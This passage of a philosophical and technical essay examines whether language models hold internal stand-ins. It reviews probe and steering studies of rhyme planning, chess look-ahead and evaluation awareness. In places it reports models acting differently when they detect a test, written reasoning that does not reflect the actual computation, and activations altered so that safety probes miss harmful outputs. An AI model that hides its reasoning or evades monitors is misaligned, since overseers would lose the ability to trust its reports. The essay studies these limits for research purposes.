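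When a researcher pushes a model's activations towards "test", the pattern of changes in its behaviour is more revealing than the size of any one change. She could check whether the model refuses more often, mentions a test in its reasoning and answers "yes" when asked whether it is being tested. If pushing in one direction changed all three, and equally large pushes in random directions changed none, it would be hard to explain that direction as only passing on a signal for a single response.

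### What would make the state a stand-in

Philosophers have tried to turn such considerations into criteria. Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three for whether part of a model represents a property:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property, which a probe can help to establish.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to do its task, so removing it should make the model do worse.
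- **Misrepresentation.** The state can be wrong. If a researcher changes it to carry false information, the rest of the model should proceed as though that information were true.

These criteria rule out many things, including the sender's address on the parcel, which fails the use criterion. A feature that changes the output by disrupting everything at once would probably fail the misrepresentation criterion, because the model would not behave as though anything in particular were true.

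Harding's criteria may not rule out every state that merely relays a signal. A spark plug's firing rate carries information about the accelerator pedal, and the engine depends on that rate. If a mechanic tampered with the ignition, the engine might well run as though the driver were pressing the pedal. On a loose reading of the criteria, the firing rate would represent the pedal, which is the sort of result Ramsey warns against. A stricter reading would have to explain why the faulty rate is false and not merely unwanted, an explanation radical enactivists also demand.

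In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein ask for more because they are interested in states that resemble beliefs. Their criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. An accurate state is right about most of what one would expect the model to know. Coherence requires the probe's readings to be consistent with each other. If they imply a 90% chance that a prompt is a test and a 70% chance that it isn't, the state is a poor candidate for a belief. Uniformity requires the same direction to work across subjects, and use requires the state to guide what the model does.

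The probe that reads only format would fail the uniformity criterion if tested on coding tasks. The coherence criterion is more helpful for ruling out relays, because it applies to a family of states that constrain one another. This is close to Haugeland's requirement that a stand-in belong to a general scheme, which a spark plug seems unlikely to meet.

If a state meets all these criteria, researchers still have to determine what it stands in for. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that many language models have direct contact only with text, so it is unclear whether they can represent the world beyond it. A state that seems to stand in for being tested might instead stand in for text that resembles a benchmark question.

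Prompts that look different from what they are would separate these possibilities. A student may paste an old exam question into a chat for help with homework, and an examiner may write a test that reads like a casual request for a recipe. If the state follows the look of the text in both cases, the narrower interpretation is better. The comparison is fair only if the prompt contains some other clue to its origin, since no system could recognise a perfectly disguised test from the text alone.

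### Describing networks without representations

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) asks whether the behaviour of language models depends partly on representation-based processing or entirely on memorisation and table look-up. Pure look-up would be the extreme case of a capacity without internal representations, but a table covering every possible prompt would be as impractical as one listing an agent's best actions.

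Other anti-representational readings don't depend on such a table. Facchin warns that assuming cognitive mechanisms must be representational can hold back research and encourage too loose a concept of representation. He credits J. Largo's *Beyond representation* (2025) with a similar point about intelligence. Largo denies that real intelligence requires representations with meaning. Even if people or language models have such representations, Largo argues, there is no good reason to think that their meaning causally explains behaviour. Largo would instead attribute intelligence by observable and measurable criteria.

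The causal argument resembles Kohar's and is open to the same reply. Applied to steering, the argument implies that a change in the output shows the effect of a direction's numbers, but not that their meaning caused the change.

Largo's preference for observable criteria is harder to apply to evaluation awareness. Researchers look inside models partly because they worry that a model might behave differently when it detects a test, which would make its behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. But observable criteria could include measurements of activations, and a researcher could use those without settling whether they reveal a representation.

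*Debt-free intelligence* (Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues, 2022) offers a more detailed interpretation of how networks can work without models of the world, though it discusses autoencoders rather than language models. An autoencoder learns to copy its input to its output through a middle layer too narrow to hold the whole input. For example, if every input is a pair such as (3, 6) or (5, 10), the autoencoder can pass on just the first number and double it to recover the second.

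On the standard interpretation, the middle layer represents the causes behind the data, and the second half of the network models how those causes produce the data. Davies-Barton and colleagues think this interpretation is unnecessary. They draw on a 2020 paper by Hasson and colleagues, who argue that a large network with plenty of data can fit it directly and handle new cases by interpolation, which means placing them among similar past ones. On this view, the network becomes attuned to structure in its inputs, much as Gibson thought animals become attuned to structure in light.

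The designers of such a network build in assumptions, for instance that similar inputs should get similar outputs. Davies-Barton and colleagues reply that such an assumption is knowledge for the designer but not for the network. They compare the network to the larva of a water beetle, which finds prey on the surface of a pond by swimming towards light. This works because the light reliably comes from above, but the larva doesn't need to represent that fact.

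This is a plausible description of how an autoencoder learns, but it is weaker evidence about what the trained network contains. The second half of the network must reconstruct the input from the middle layer alone. A single number that lets it recover both members of a pair is a reasonable candidate for a stand-in. Davies-Barton and colleagues don't claim to have refuted this interpretation. Following Hasson and colleagues, they accept that one can describe such a network as implementing a model of the data, and they say it would take much more work to show that the ecological description is better.

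The two descriptions sometimes lead to different predictions. If all the training pairs had first numbers between 0 and 10, a network that only interpolates would probably do badly on (50, 100), while one that had learned to double would do well. The same test could work for language models, but it is harder to be sure that a prompt is new to a model whose training text may include millions of similar ones.

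### Where these arguments lose some of their force

Facchin exempts the simplest sonar network because it has no hidden layer, but Llama has dozens. Those layers may still not contain representations, and Facchin cites a growing number of papers, including the one by Davies-Barton and colleagues, that examine apparently representational systems and find no representations. But an anti-representationalist who argues that a language model has none has to base the argument on what its hidden layers do.

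The argument that the environment supplies the information is also easier to test on a language model than on a person. Nobody can list everything Benedetta saw and heard between Malpensa and the Cathedral, but a researcher can save every word of a prompt and every activation it produces. When the model has no tools or other sources to consult, whatever it uses must come from the prompt or its connections, apart from any randomness in how it picks words.

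A researcher can test whether a model depends on external cues by removing or changing them. If she suspects that it relies on its own written notes, she can delete them and let it continue. If she suspects that it is responding only to exam wording, she can rewrite the prompts so that tests and ordinary requests use the same wording. She can also keep the text fixed and copy activations from one run into another, which separates the effect of an inner state from that of the words. Studies of planning, which test whether a model has prepared a later word before writing it, depend on this kind of control.

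For some purposes, it doesn't matter much whether the capacity requires an internal representation. Someone who wants an alarm that goes off when a model detects a test needs only a signal that reliably correlates with that detection, just as a smoke alarm is useful whether or not its circuit represents fire.

Reliability is hard to achieve, though. Suppose that a probe flags 90% of tests and 10% of ordinary prompts, and that only one prompt in 100 is a test. Out of 10,000 prompts, it will flag 90 tests and 990 ordinary prompts, so about 92% of the prompts it flags will not be tests. If the probe relies on format, it will also fail when the format changes.

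Whether a model uses the state that a probe detects matters in practice. If the state only correlates with a behaviour and the model doesn't use it, the model can change the behaviour without changing the state. A state that guides the behaviour is harder to bypass, though there may be other routes to the same output. Nguyen and colleagues cite Bailey and colleagues (2025), who produced the same harmful outputs with altered activations that safety probes failed to detect.

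## What probes for planning have found

A plan concerns something absent, such as a word nobody has written yet or a move nobody has made. If a researcher can read a coming rhyme from a language model's activations several words early, it is tempting to say that she has found a stand-in for it. But activations can predict later text for a duller reason. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two explanations:

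- **Pre-caching.** The model computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later one, even if it does nothing for the present prediction.
- **Breadcrumbs.** The model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and the results happen to help later as well.

Pre-caching looks more like a stand-in for something in the future than breadcrumbs do, because pre-cached information is there for later use, whereas breadcrumbs may help later but would have been there anyway. But preparing something for later use isn't enough to make it a stand-in, just as onions chopped in the morning for the evening's soup don't represent the soup.

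### Work done early

Wu and colleagues separated the two explanations by changing how a network learns. In ordinary training, the error at each position adjusts the computation at that position and at all earlier ones:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, for j ≥ i

Here θᵢ is the network's weights as used at position i, and ℓⱼ is the error at position j. The terms with j > i train the network to compute information at position i that reduces error at later positions. "Myopic" training drops those terms, so it does not train the network to compute information solely for later use, though information computed for the current prediction can still help with later ones.

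In the first, artificial task, the network received a random number x and a switch at each position. It had to repeat x when the switch was off and add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers when it was on. The sine of the current number was never useful immediately. Even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so that a given sine had a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of never being needed, the ordinary network learned to compute the sines in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

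On natural text, the difference was much smaller. A network with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, had an average error of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could not use earlier words at all had an error of 5.33. Using earlier words therefore reduced the error by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93, or 94% as much, with myopic training. Wu and colleagues concluded that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs, but they found more pre-caching in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Those models are tiny by present standards, so the measurements are more dated than the distinction between breadcrumbs and pre-caching.

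*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines the same question in Gemma 2, a later family of Google models. The more a feature looked pre-cached, the less a linear map relied on it to predict tokens up to five places ahead. The paper treats this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

An average over ordinary text could miss planning that happens only in the few places that need it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in artificial grammar tasks, where nearby symbols largely determine one another, the computation before each output carried information mainly about the next few symbols. In path-finding tasks, it also carried substantial information about later steps. Path-finding and rhyming tasks are better places to look for planning than ordinary text because an early choice can spoil a later one.

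### Moves not yet made

Some of the first good evidence came from games. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

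That result alone shows only a correlation. But the network computes separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could change the activations on the squares where later moves would land. These changes had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose next. Some parts of the network also carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. The network was therefore using information about later moves, at least in the positions the researchers chose, which were tactical puzzles that are hard to solve by rules of thumb.

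A plan should also help a system choose between alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that it processed several possible sequences of moves. This behaviour varied a lot from position to position.

Even a state that works like a plan may not determine what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network had, in the paper's term, "forgotten". The aim was to find out whether look-ahead had failed on these puzzles or had worked normally and then been overridden. The paper concludes that learned priors override look-ahead.

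*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game would respond to its moves. The researchers used probes to read plans from the agent's activations, followed the plans as they formed, and then altered them. Altering the plans changed what the agent did, whereas the recordings of rats' place cells did not test whether altering the activity would change the rats' behavior.

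During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computing time. That benefit is hard to explain by habit or by information in the surroundings, because the board doesn't change while the agent computes and so gives it no new signal. Bush and colleagues think the agent's method resembles a search that works from the start and the goal at once. The agent has to work out the consequences of a push because it receives no signal from later positions, though an anti-representationalist can point out that the visible board contains everything it needs to do so. The agent's states are good candidates for stand-ins because they concern moves it has not made and guide the moves it makes now.

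### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming verse allows a similar test in language, because a poet who wants to end a line on a particular word has to prepare for it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They broke its activations into features, which often respond to a single recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". When they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

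The researchers had expected the model to leave the rhyme until the last word, when the sound of "grab it" and the mention of a carrot would both favour "rabbit". Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They then changed these features:

- **Suppression.** When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. The hunger became "a powerful habit".
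- **Substitution.** They added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a line about grey clouds and rain, for example, it wrote that all the world was "wet and green".
- **Position.** They tried replacing "rabbit" and "habit" with "green" at each position in turn. It worked only at the line break.

The features affect both the last word and the words that prepare for it, so they are much more than a correlate. Features for two candidate words are active together, and when one is suppressed, the model uses the other, so the features also take part in a choice between alternatives. They are active outside planning too. The "green" feature responds when the model reads the word "green" in other texts, even when it is misspelt. The model therefore uses the same vehicle for a word on the page and a word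 that isn't there yet, which is roughly the offline use that Lee and Calder require.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan. They say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successes. Adding a feature by hand shows what the rest of the network can do with it, which may be more than the network usually does.

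### Planning and improvising

A model can produce a good rhyme without planning it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) proposed criteria for telling planning from improvisation. They count a feature as part of a plan if it favours a particular later token and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the later one, and removes the later token from the output. They call it improvisation if the feature favours the later token but matters only immediately before the model writes that token.

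Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, continued the line about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met the study's criteria for planning. Features for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", seemed to combine at the last moment to produce "habit".

The researchers also examined 60 programming tasks that the model had solved. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36. One planned task was to sort a list of pairs by their second item. The correct instruction contains a comma and, a little later, the number 1, which refers to the second item in that programming language. When the researchers suppressed a feature favouring "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never wrote the number.

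This criterion is less demanding than it looks, because an intervention that changes the next token often changes the rest of the program too, which removes the later token. In the sorting example, the earliest feature was in the network's first layer, at the word "sorted". The network has done very little processing at that point, so the feature may reflect a learned association between sorting and the number 1. Substitution would be a better test. If a feature for "0" made the model write a working program that sorted by the first item, the result would be harder to explain as a disruption.

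Before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, the same model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Its attempt at a task that required a mathematical formula is better evidence of a choice than the previous example. The model had features for both a correct and an incorrect continuation, and it followed the incorrect one. When the researchers suppressed the features for the incorrect continuation, the model wrote the correct formula.

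Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, break planning into two parts. In forward planning, an inner state causes the model to write a later word. In backward planning, the same state causes the model to write words that prepare for the later one. Their simplest task uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models they tested, the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a", while the largest, with 14 billion, wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it.

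Features for words like "accountant" contributed to these choices. Switching them off made "an" less likely in cases a model had gotten right, and making them five times stronger made "an" much more likely in cases a model had gotten wrong. This is causal evidence of a very short plan. It is less clear what the features stand for, because the sentence already describes an accountant. They could stand for the person described rather than the upcoming word.

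The same models showed little backward planning in rhyming couplets. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed its rhyme features at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme made that rhyme no more likely than its original words did. It mostly wrote the second line with little planning, then took the rhyme sound from the first line near the end. Hanna and Ameisen did find a few features that prepared for a whole phrase, such as one for "night" that was active before "in the night".

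### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached the more generous conclusion that implicit planning is a universal mechanism. They steered each model from one rhyme to another by adding the difference between the two rhymes' mean activations at the end of the first line. Most of the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

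They also tested whether the middle of the second line had adapted to the intended rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" leads easily to "light", even without a rhyme to follow. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and did so about as often for steered lines as for unsteered ones. This is decent evidence of backward planning, from a different test than Hanna and Ameisen's. However, words such as "light" and "night" also share a subject, so steering towards their rhyme may partly have steered the model towards writing about evenings.

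A bigger problem with calling this planning is that, in most of the models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line, where the text already contains a word with the right sound. Changing the activations there alters the information the model later uses to choose a rhyme, so the rhyme would change whether or not the model had planned it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities by copying activations between runs. They gave a model one line ending in "fright" and an otherwise identical line ending in "fear". Then they copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". If the model had already chosen its rhyme at the line break, copying the activations there should change the rhyme. These are the results for four of their models when they copied all the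 layers at once:

| Model | New rhyme after copying at the first line's last word | New rhyme after copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of information at the line break. Around its 30th layer, the influence on the rhyme shifted from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the components that carry information between positions. Copying only what those heads passed to the line break from the last word changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, while replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer changed it in 63%. Doing the same copying with random sets of five heads had no effect.

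Yet linear probes could also read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models. This is a clear case of a probe finding information that a model doesn't use for the task. Someone who ran only the probes would have concluded that all three model families plan the rhyme.

Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B, while Maar and colleagues could steer the much smaller Gemma 2 9B at the line break. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for the copying experiments, so their percentages are rough. The experiments also don't show whether Gemma-3-27B normally uses rhyme information from the line break or is affected by it only when someone inserts a different rhyme there.

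### The rhyme without a stand-in

Anti-representationalists have a good explanation for the Qwen and Llama models. The word "fright" stays in the text while the model writes the second line. The model can use that word when it produces the rhyme, so it does not need an earlier record of "night". The rhyme is an absent target, but the surroundings supply the information, as Facchin argues they usually do.

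This explanation doesn't work for the poems in which Lindsey and colleagues added "green", because nothing in the first line would prompt that word. The best non-representational alternative is probably that the carrot and the sound of "grab it" dispose Claude 3.5 Haiku to write "rabbit". That disposition favours words that often occur near "rabbit", such as "starving", and these make "rabbit" more likely still. On this account, "rabbit" is an attractor for the line, and adding the "green" feature replaces it with another attractor.

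The account explains why the model writes "habit" when "rabbit" is suppressed, and why some of the earlier words change. It doesn't explain as well when the word appears. A general readiness to write "green" should make the word more likely anywhere in the line, perhaps immediately, but the model usually put the added word at the end and wrote a suitable sentence leading up to it. After a line about boxes of books, it wrote about shelves of stories, "vibrant and green". One small change produced different adjustments in different poems, all leading to the same word. A list of separate dispositions doesn't explain why they all changed together, which was also the difficulty with Schlosser's holiday plans.

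An anti-representationalist could add a disposition to save a favoured word for the end of the line. But then one state would determine which word to use, another where to put it, and the rest of the sentence would adapt to both, which is close to what most people mean by a plan.

The "rabbit" features still differ from the usual examples of representation. They are not much like a map, whereas the chess network's states are at least laid out square by square, and they aren't obviously true or false. When researchers add "green", the model writes a different line, which isn't a mistake about anything. Harding's requirement that a representation can be wrong is therefore awkward to apply to plans, which a system can carry out or abandon. But Ramsey's question about what job the state does has a fairly definite answer, which is that it determines which word the rest of the line has to lead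 to.

### Plans on the page

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output and implicit when it exists only in the activations. The difference matters for safety because people can read an explicit plan. Hanna and Ameisen worry that implicit planning could let a model pursue hidden goals without alerting anyone who monitors its text. However, they found little complex planning in the Qwen models.

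An explicit plan is a public representation, and a model can use it as the bartender uses the row of glasses. For example, if a model has written that it will sort a list and then take the last three items, it can look back at the plan for the second step after sorting.

Even in verse, the words already written can be enough to predict what comes next. When Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, the second often still led to its rhyme. Once a model has written "bathed in a golden", an internal plan for "light" would add little to the prediction. If a probe finds no plan at that point, there may still have been an earlier one that shaped the line.

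A model does not always follow the plan it writes. Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify those answers. Maar and colleagues cite these experiments and interpret the result as implicit planning, since the model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the steps leading to it. If so, the written reasoning is partly a result of the answer, even though it looks like the source.

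Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave a misleading account of its arithmetic. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for 36 + 59, it answered 95, then said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. Its activations indicated a different method, in which one set of features estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out that it ended in 5. The explanation came after the answer and so could not have guided the calculation, but it shows that a model can describe a familiar procedure without having used it.

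Written steps can also help for reasons unrelated to their content. In experiments with multiplication, Wu and colleagues found signs of pre-caching at filler tokens, which add no content but give the network more positions at which to compute. A sentence of reasoning might help in the same way, as a person might say "let me see" to gain time before answering.

A researcher could test this by editing the text. Suppose she changes "take the last three items" to "take the first three items" and lets the model continue. If it takes the first three, the sentence is guiding it. If she replaces the sentence with filler of the same length and the model still takes the last three, it must be getting the information elsewhere. That information might come from a plan in its activations, but the model might also have recomputed the step from the original question. To tell these apart, she would also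 have to remove the relevant part of the question and make sure the model couldn't use any activations already computed from it.

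## What probes for evaluation awareness have found

Evaluation awareness is a model's capacity to tell that it is being tested, and possibly to act on it. Studies of it bear on Clark and Toribio's argument only if their tests vary enough to make being tested an abstract target. If every test in a study is a multiple-choice question and no ordinary prompt is, a model can tell them apart by the answer letters, which is no more representation-hungry than a governor's response to engine speed. If the tests are varied enough that no single sign identifies them all, recognising one is more like recognising the pope's belongings.

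### The first positive results

Needham and colleagues (2025) showed language models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that the models reached an AUROC of about 0.83, against a human upper bound of about 0.92. The models clearly detected some difference between the two kinds of transcript, but the question itself mentions testing, so the result doesn't show that they would have noticed a test unprompted.

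Nguyen and colleagues used probes partly to avoid that problem. Their best probes from six training sets had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829. One probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four collections for studying deception as tests. They took this as a sign that such prompts already look artificial to the model. But their review of individual prompts suggests a simpler explanation for some of these results. The prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and some maths questions from ordinary users got test-like scores because they resembled benchmark problems.

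Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of probe to 15 models ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, and reported that the scores rose predictably with size. If so, the most capable models would also be the hardest to test, which would be worrying. However, a probe can score well by detecting only format.

### Ordinary requests rewritten as exam questions

Devbunova separated where a prompt came from and how it was laid out, using four sets of prompts:

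| | From a test | From a user |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from three standard benchmarks | Users' requests, rewritten in benchmark format |
| **Free-form** | Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Users' requests as written |

Another language model rewrote the original requests as benchmark questions, for instance by turning a request into a question with four lettered options. Devbunova matched the lengths of the two sets, with 1,076 items in each, and removed any answers that the rewriting had added by accident.

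The usual way to train a probe is to contrast benchmark questions with users' requests as written. These differ in both source and format, so the probe can use either. Devbunova trained one this way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then tried it on the other two sets. For a second probe, which she called "paired", she used all four sets, so that format no longer predicted whether a prompt came from a test. These are the shares that each probe classified as tests, at one of the later layers:

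| Prompts | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, the probe classified 0% of users' requests as tests in their original form and 94.5% in benchmark format. Among prompts in that format, the share classified as tests differed by only 4.3 percentage points between those from benchmarks and those from users. Rewriting the requests in formal, academic language without a template had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not tone. Results at other layers were very similar.

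This is strong evidence that the usual probe doesn't detect where a prompt came from, but weaker evidence about what the model takes the prompt to be. A person who saw only a rewritten request, with its four lettered options, would probably also guess that it was a test question. An internal state that represents being tested could be wrongly active for the same reason, because nothing in the prompt indicates that a user sent it. Devbunova claims only that the usual probes fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

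Devbunova trained the paired probe on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested it on the other 20%, so its much better results could come from learning the signatures of the four sets, such as the rewriting model's turns of phrase. Its perfect score on dialogue openings is suspicious because an opening line, taken out of its original exercise, need not contain any sign of a test. The probe may instead have detected which collection the line came from. Devbunova describes these lines as only an approximation of a conversational test.

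As a harder check, Devbunova tried both probes on 920 prompts from elsewhere, all harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. This is evidence against the paired probe as a general detector of tests, but it isn't decisive, because a model might reasonably treat a harmful request as genuine. A better check would be to train a probe on several collections of tests and try it on others left out of the training.

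### Whether larger models rely less on format

Larger models may use a wider range of cues to tell tests from ordinary use. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with up to about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as one or the other and explain their answers, which another model then sorted by the reasons given. In the models with fewer than five billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In the largest, this fell to about 60%, while remembered benchmarks and reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%.

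A model's explanation may not describe what it did, as Claude's account of its addition showed, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token (a word or piece of a word) contributed to the answer in two models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total estimated contribution in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one.

For the smaller model, then, spotting a test is closer to avoiding an obstacle, since it relies mostly on a few conspicuous signs. The larger model uses more of the prompt, which better fits Clark and Toribio's idea of an abstract target. But it could still be using a longer list of separate cues rather than bringing them under one inner state.

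### Thirty-six ways to describe the situation

Noël tested whether different descriptions of an evaluation produce the same probe direction. The experiment used six descriptions telling a model that it was being evaluated and six telling it that it was in ordinary use. Each of the 36 pairs gave a direction, calculated as a difference of means. The same task followed every description, so only the framing could make the directions differ.

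The choice of framing changed what the probes implied about model size. On four Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, one evaluation framing told the model that an oversight team was monitoring a trial. Noël paired this framing with different descriptions of ordinary use and measured the correlation between probe score and the logarithm of model size:

| Description of ordinary use | Correlation with size |
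|---|---|
| Halfway through a job for a user | +0.94 |
| Answering requests from an app | −0.02 |
| Chatting privately with an ordinary person | −0.82 |

Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Each correlation was based on only four models, which is very few. But the trends were not just noise, since the trends for the combinations agreed well between the two halves when Noël split the test prompts. Correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families.

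This makes it hard to conclude from one framing that larger models are more aware of tests. Chaudhary and colleagues found a positive correlation with model size and Manek (2026) found a negative one, and both fall within Noël's range. That doesn't refute Chaudhary and colleagues, whose 15 models varied much more in size. When Noël corrected their result for the advantage of picking the best layer, the correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. Checking their result against scrambled directions would have required running all 15 models again.

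The directions are more relevant to Clark and Toribio's prediction. Noël compared them by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Directions from the same framings but different halves of the prompts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different combinations averaged 0.37, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees.

One can think of each direction as a sum of three parts, plus a small remainder:

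dᵢⱼ = c + aᵢ + bⱼ

Here c is common to all 36 directions, aᵢ is specific to the evaluation framing, and bⱼ is specific to the description of ordinary use. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in direction to c, 39.9% to aᵢ and 31.5% to bⱼ.

The average of 0.37 slightly overstates the common part, because some directions share a framing. Any one direction has the same evaluation framing as 5 of the other 35, and the same description of ordinary use as another 5. If the three parts are unrelated, the expected average is

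0.273 + (5/35) × (0.399 + 0.315) ≈ 0.375

which matches the result. Two directions with neither framing in common would have a cosine of only about 0.27.

The measured c lies between two extremes. It would make up almost all of each direction if the probes detected only the common inner state that Clark and Toribio predicted. It would be close to zero if the probes had nothing in common, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

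The directions could reflect a common state even if they share only a small common part, because a difference of means picks up everything that distinguishes two sets of prompts, including whether they mention a leaderboard or an oversight team. Similarly, a housekeeper's brain would respond differently to a ring and a mitre even if both also led to one state for the pope's belongings. Averaging all 36 directions would reduce the framing-specific parts to about a sixth. The common part would then make up about 70% of the average direction's squared length (0.273 out of 0.392), so the average is a better place to look for a common state than any single direction.

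Even so, the common part might not be a state that represents being tested. The three descriptions of ordinary use that Noël quotes all deny that anyone is grading the model, so c might partly reflect the difference between asserting and denying supervision. Noël's prompts also state the situation outright, so the model doesn't have to recognise a test from its varied appearances, just as a housekeeper doesn't have to recognise the pope's belongings if a label reads "this belongs to the pope".

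Here too, Noël criticises the measurement rather than the models. Among the Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in probe scores. A single probe score is therefore of very little use for comparing models, but this is not evidence that the models lack the state the probe is meant to measure.

### What models register and what they say

If a model has a state that stands for being tested, that state might influence whether the model mentions a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this connection in six models with public weights, ranging from 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built directions from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. At the best layer, each direction separated questions from an honesty benchmark from real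 users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed close to 0.5.

They then generated three answers to each of 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark. A separate model rated how much each answer showed awareness of being tested, from 0 for none to 3 for changing the answer because of it. In every model, at least 93.9% of answers scored 0. The probe's score for a question barely predicted the judge's score. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and random directions generally predicted it about as well.

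The probe failed to predict the statements, but this is weaker evidence that the inner state and the statements are unconnected. All the questions came from the same benchmark, so the probe could not use the difference between tests and ordinary messages, which it had detected well. There were also very few statements to predict. Heidari and colleagues report mutual information below 0.04 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Given how rare the statements were, even a perfect predictor could have shared at most about 0.24 nats with the judge's scores for Olmo3-32B, the model with the most positive scores, and about 0.014 nats for Nemotron3-49B.

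The judge's scores were themselves uncertain. When Heidari and colleagues used a looser scoring prompt with a scale from 0 to 100, the judge found some awareness in 57% to 67% of answers from the Olmo models with further training, up from 3% to 6% under the original prompt. In a sample of the disagreements, they found that the judge mostly gave credit under the looser prompt for talk about instructions or an assigned role, so the original scoring seems more sensible. Neither set of scores had a meaningful link with the probe.

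Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models towards the "evaluation" end of their directions. The judge's average score rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and some settings produced empty answers. Steering along a direction can therefore change what a model says even when the direction barely predicts what the model says.

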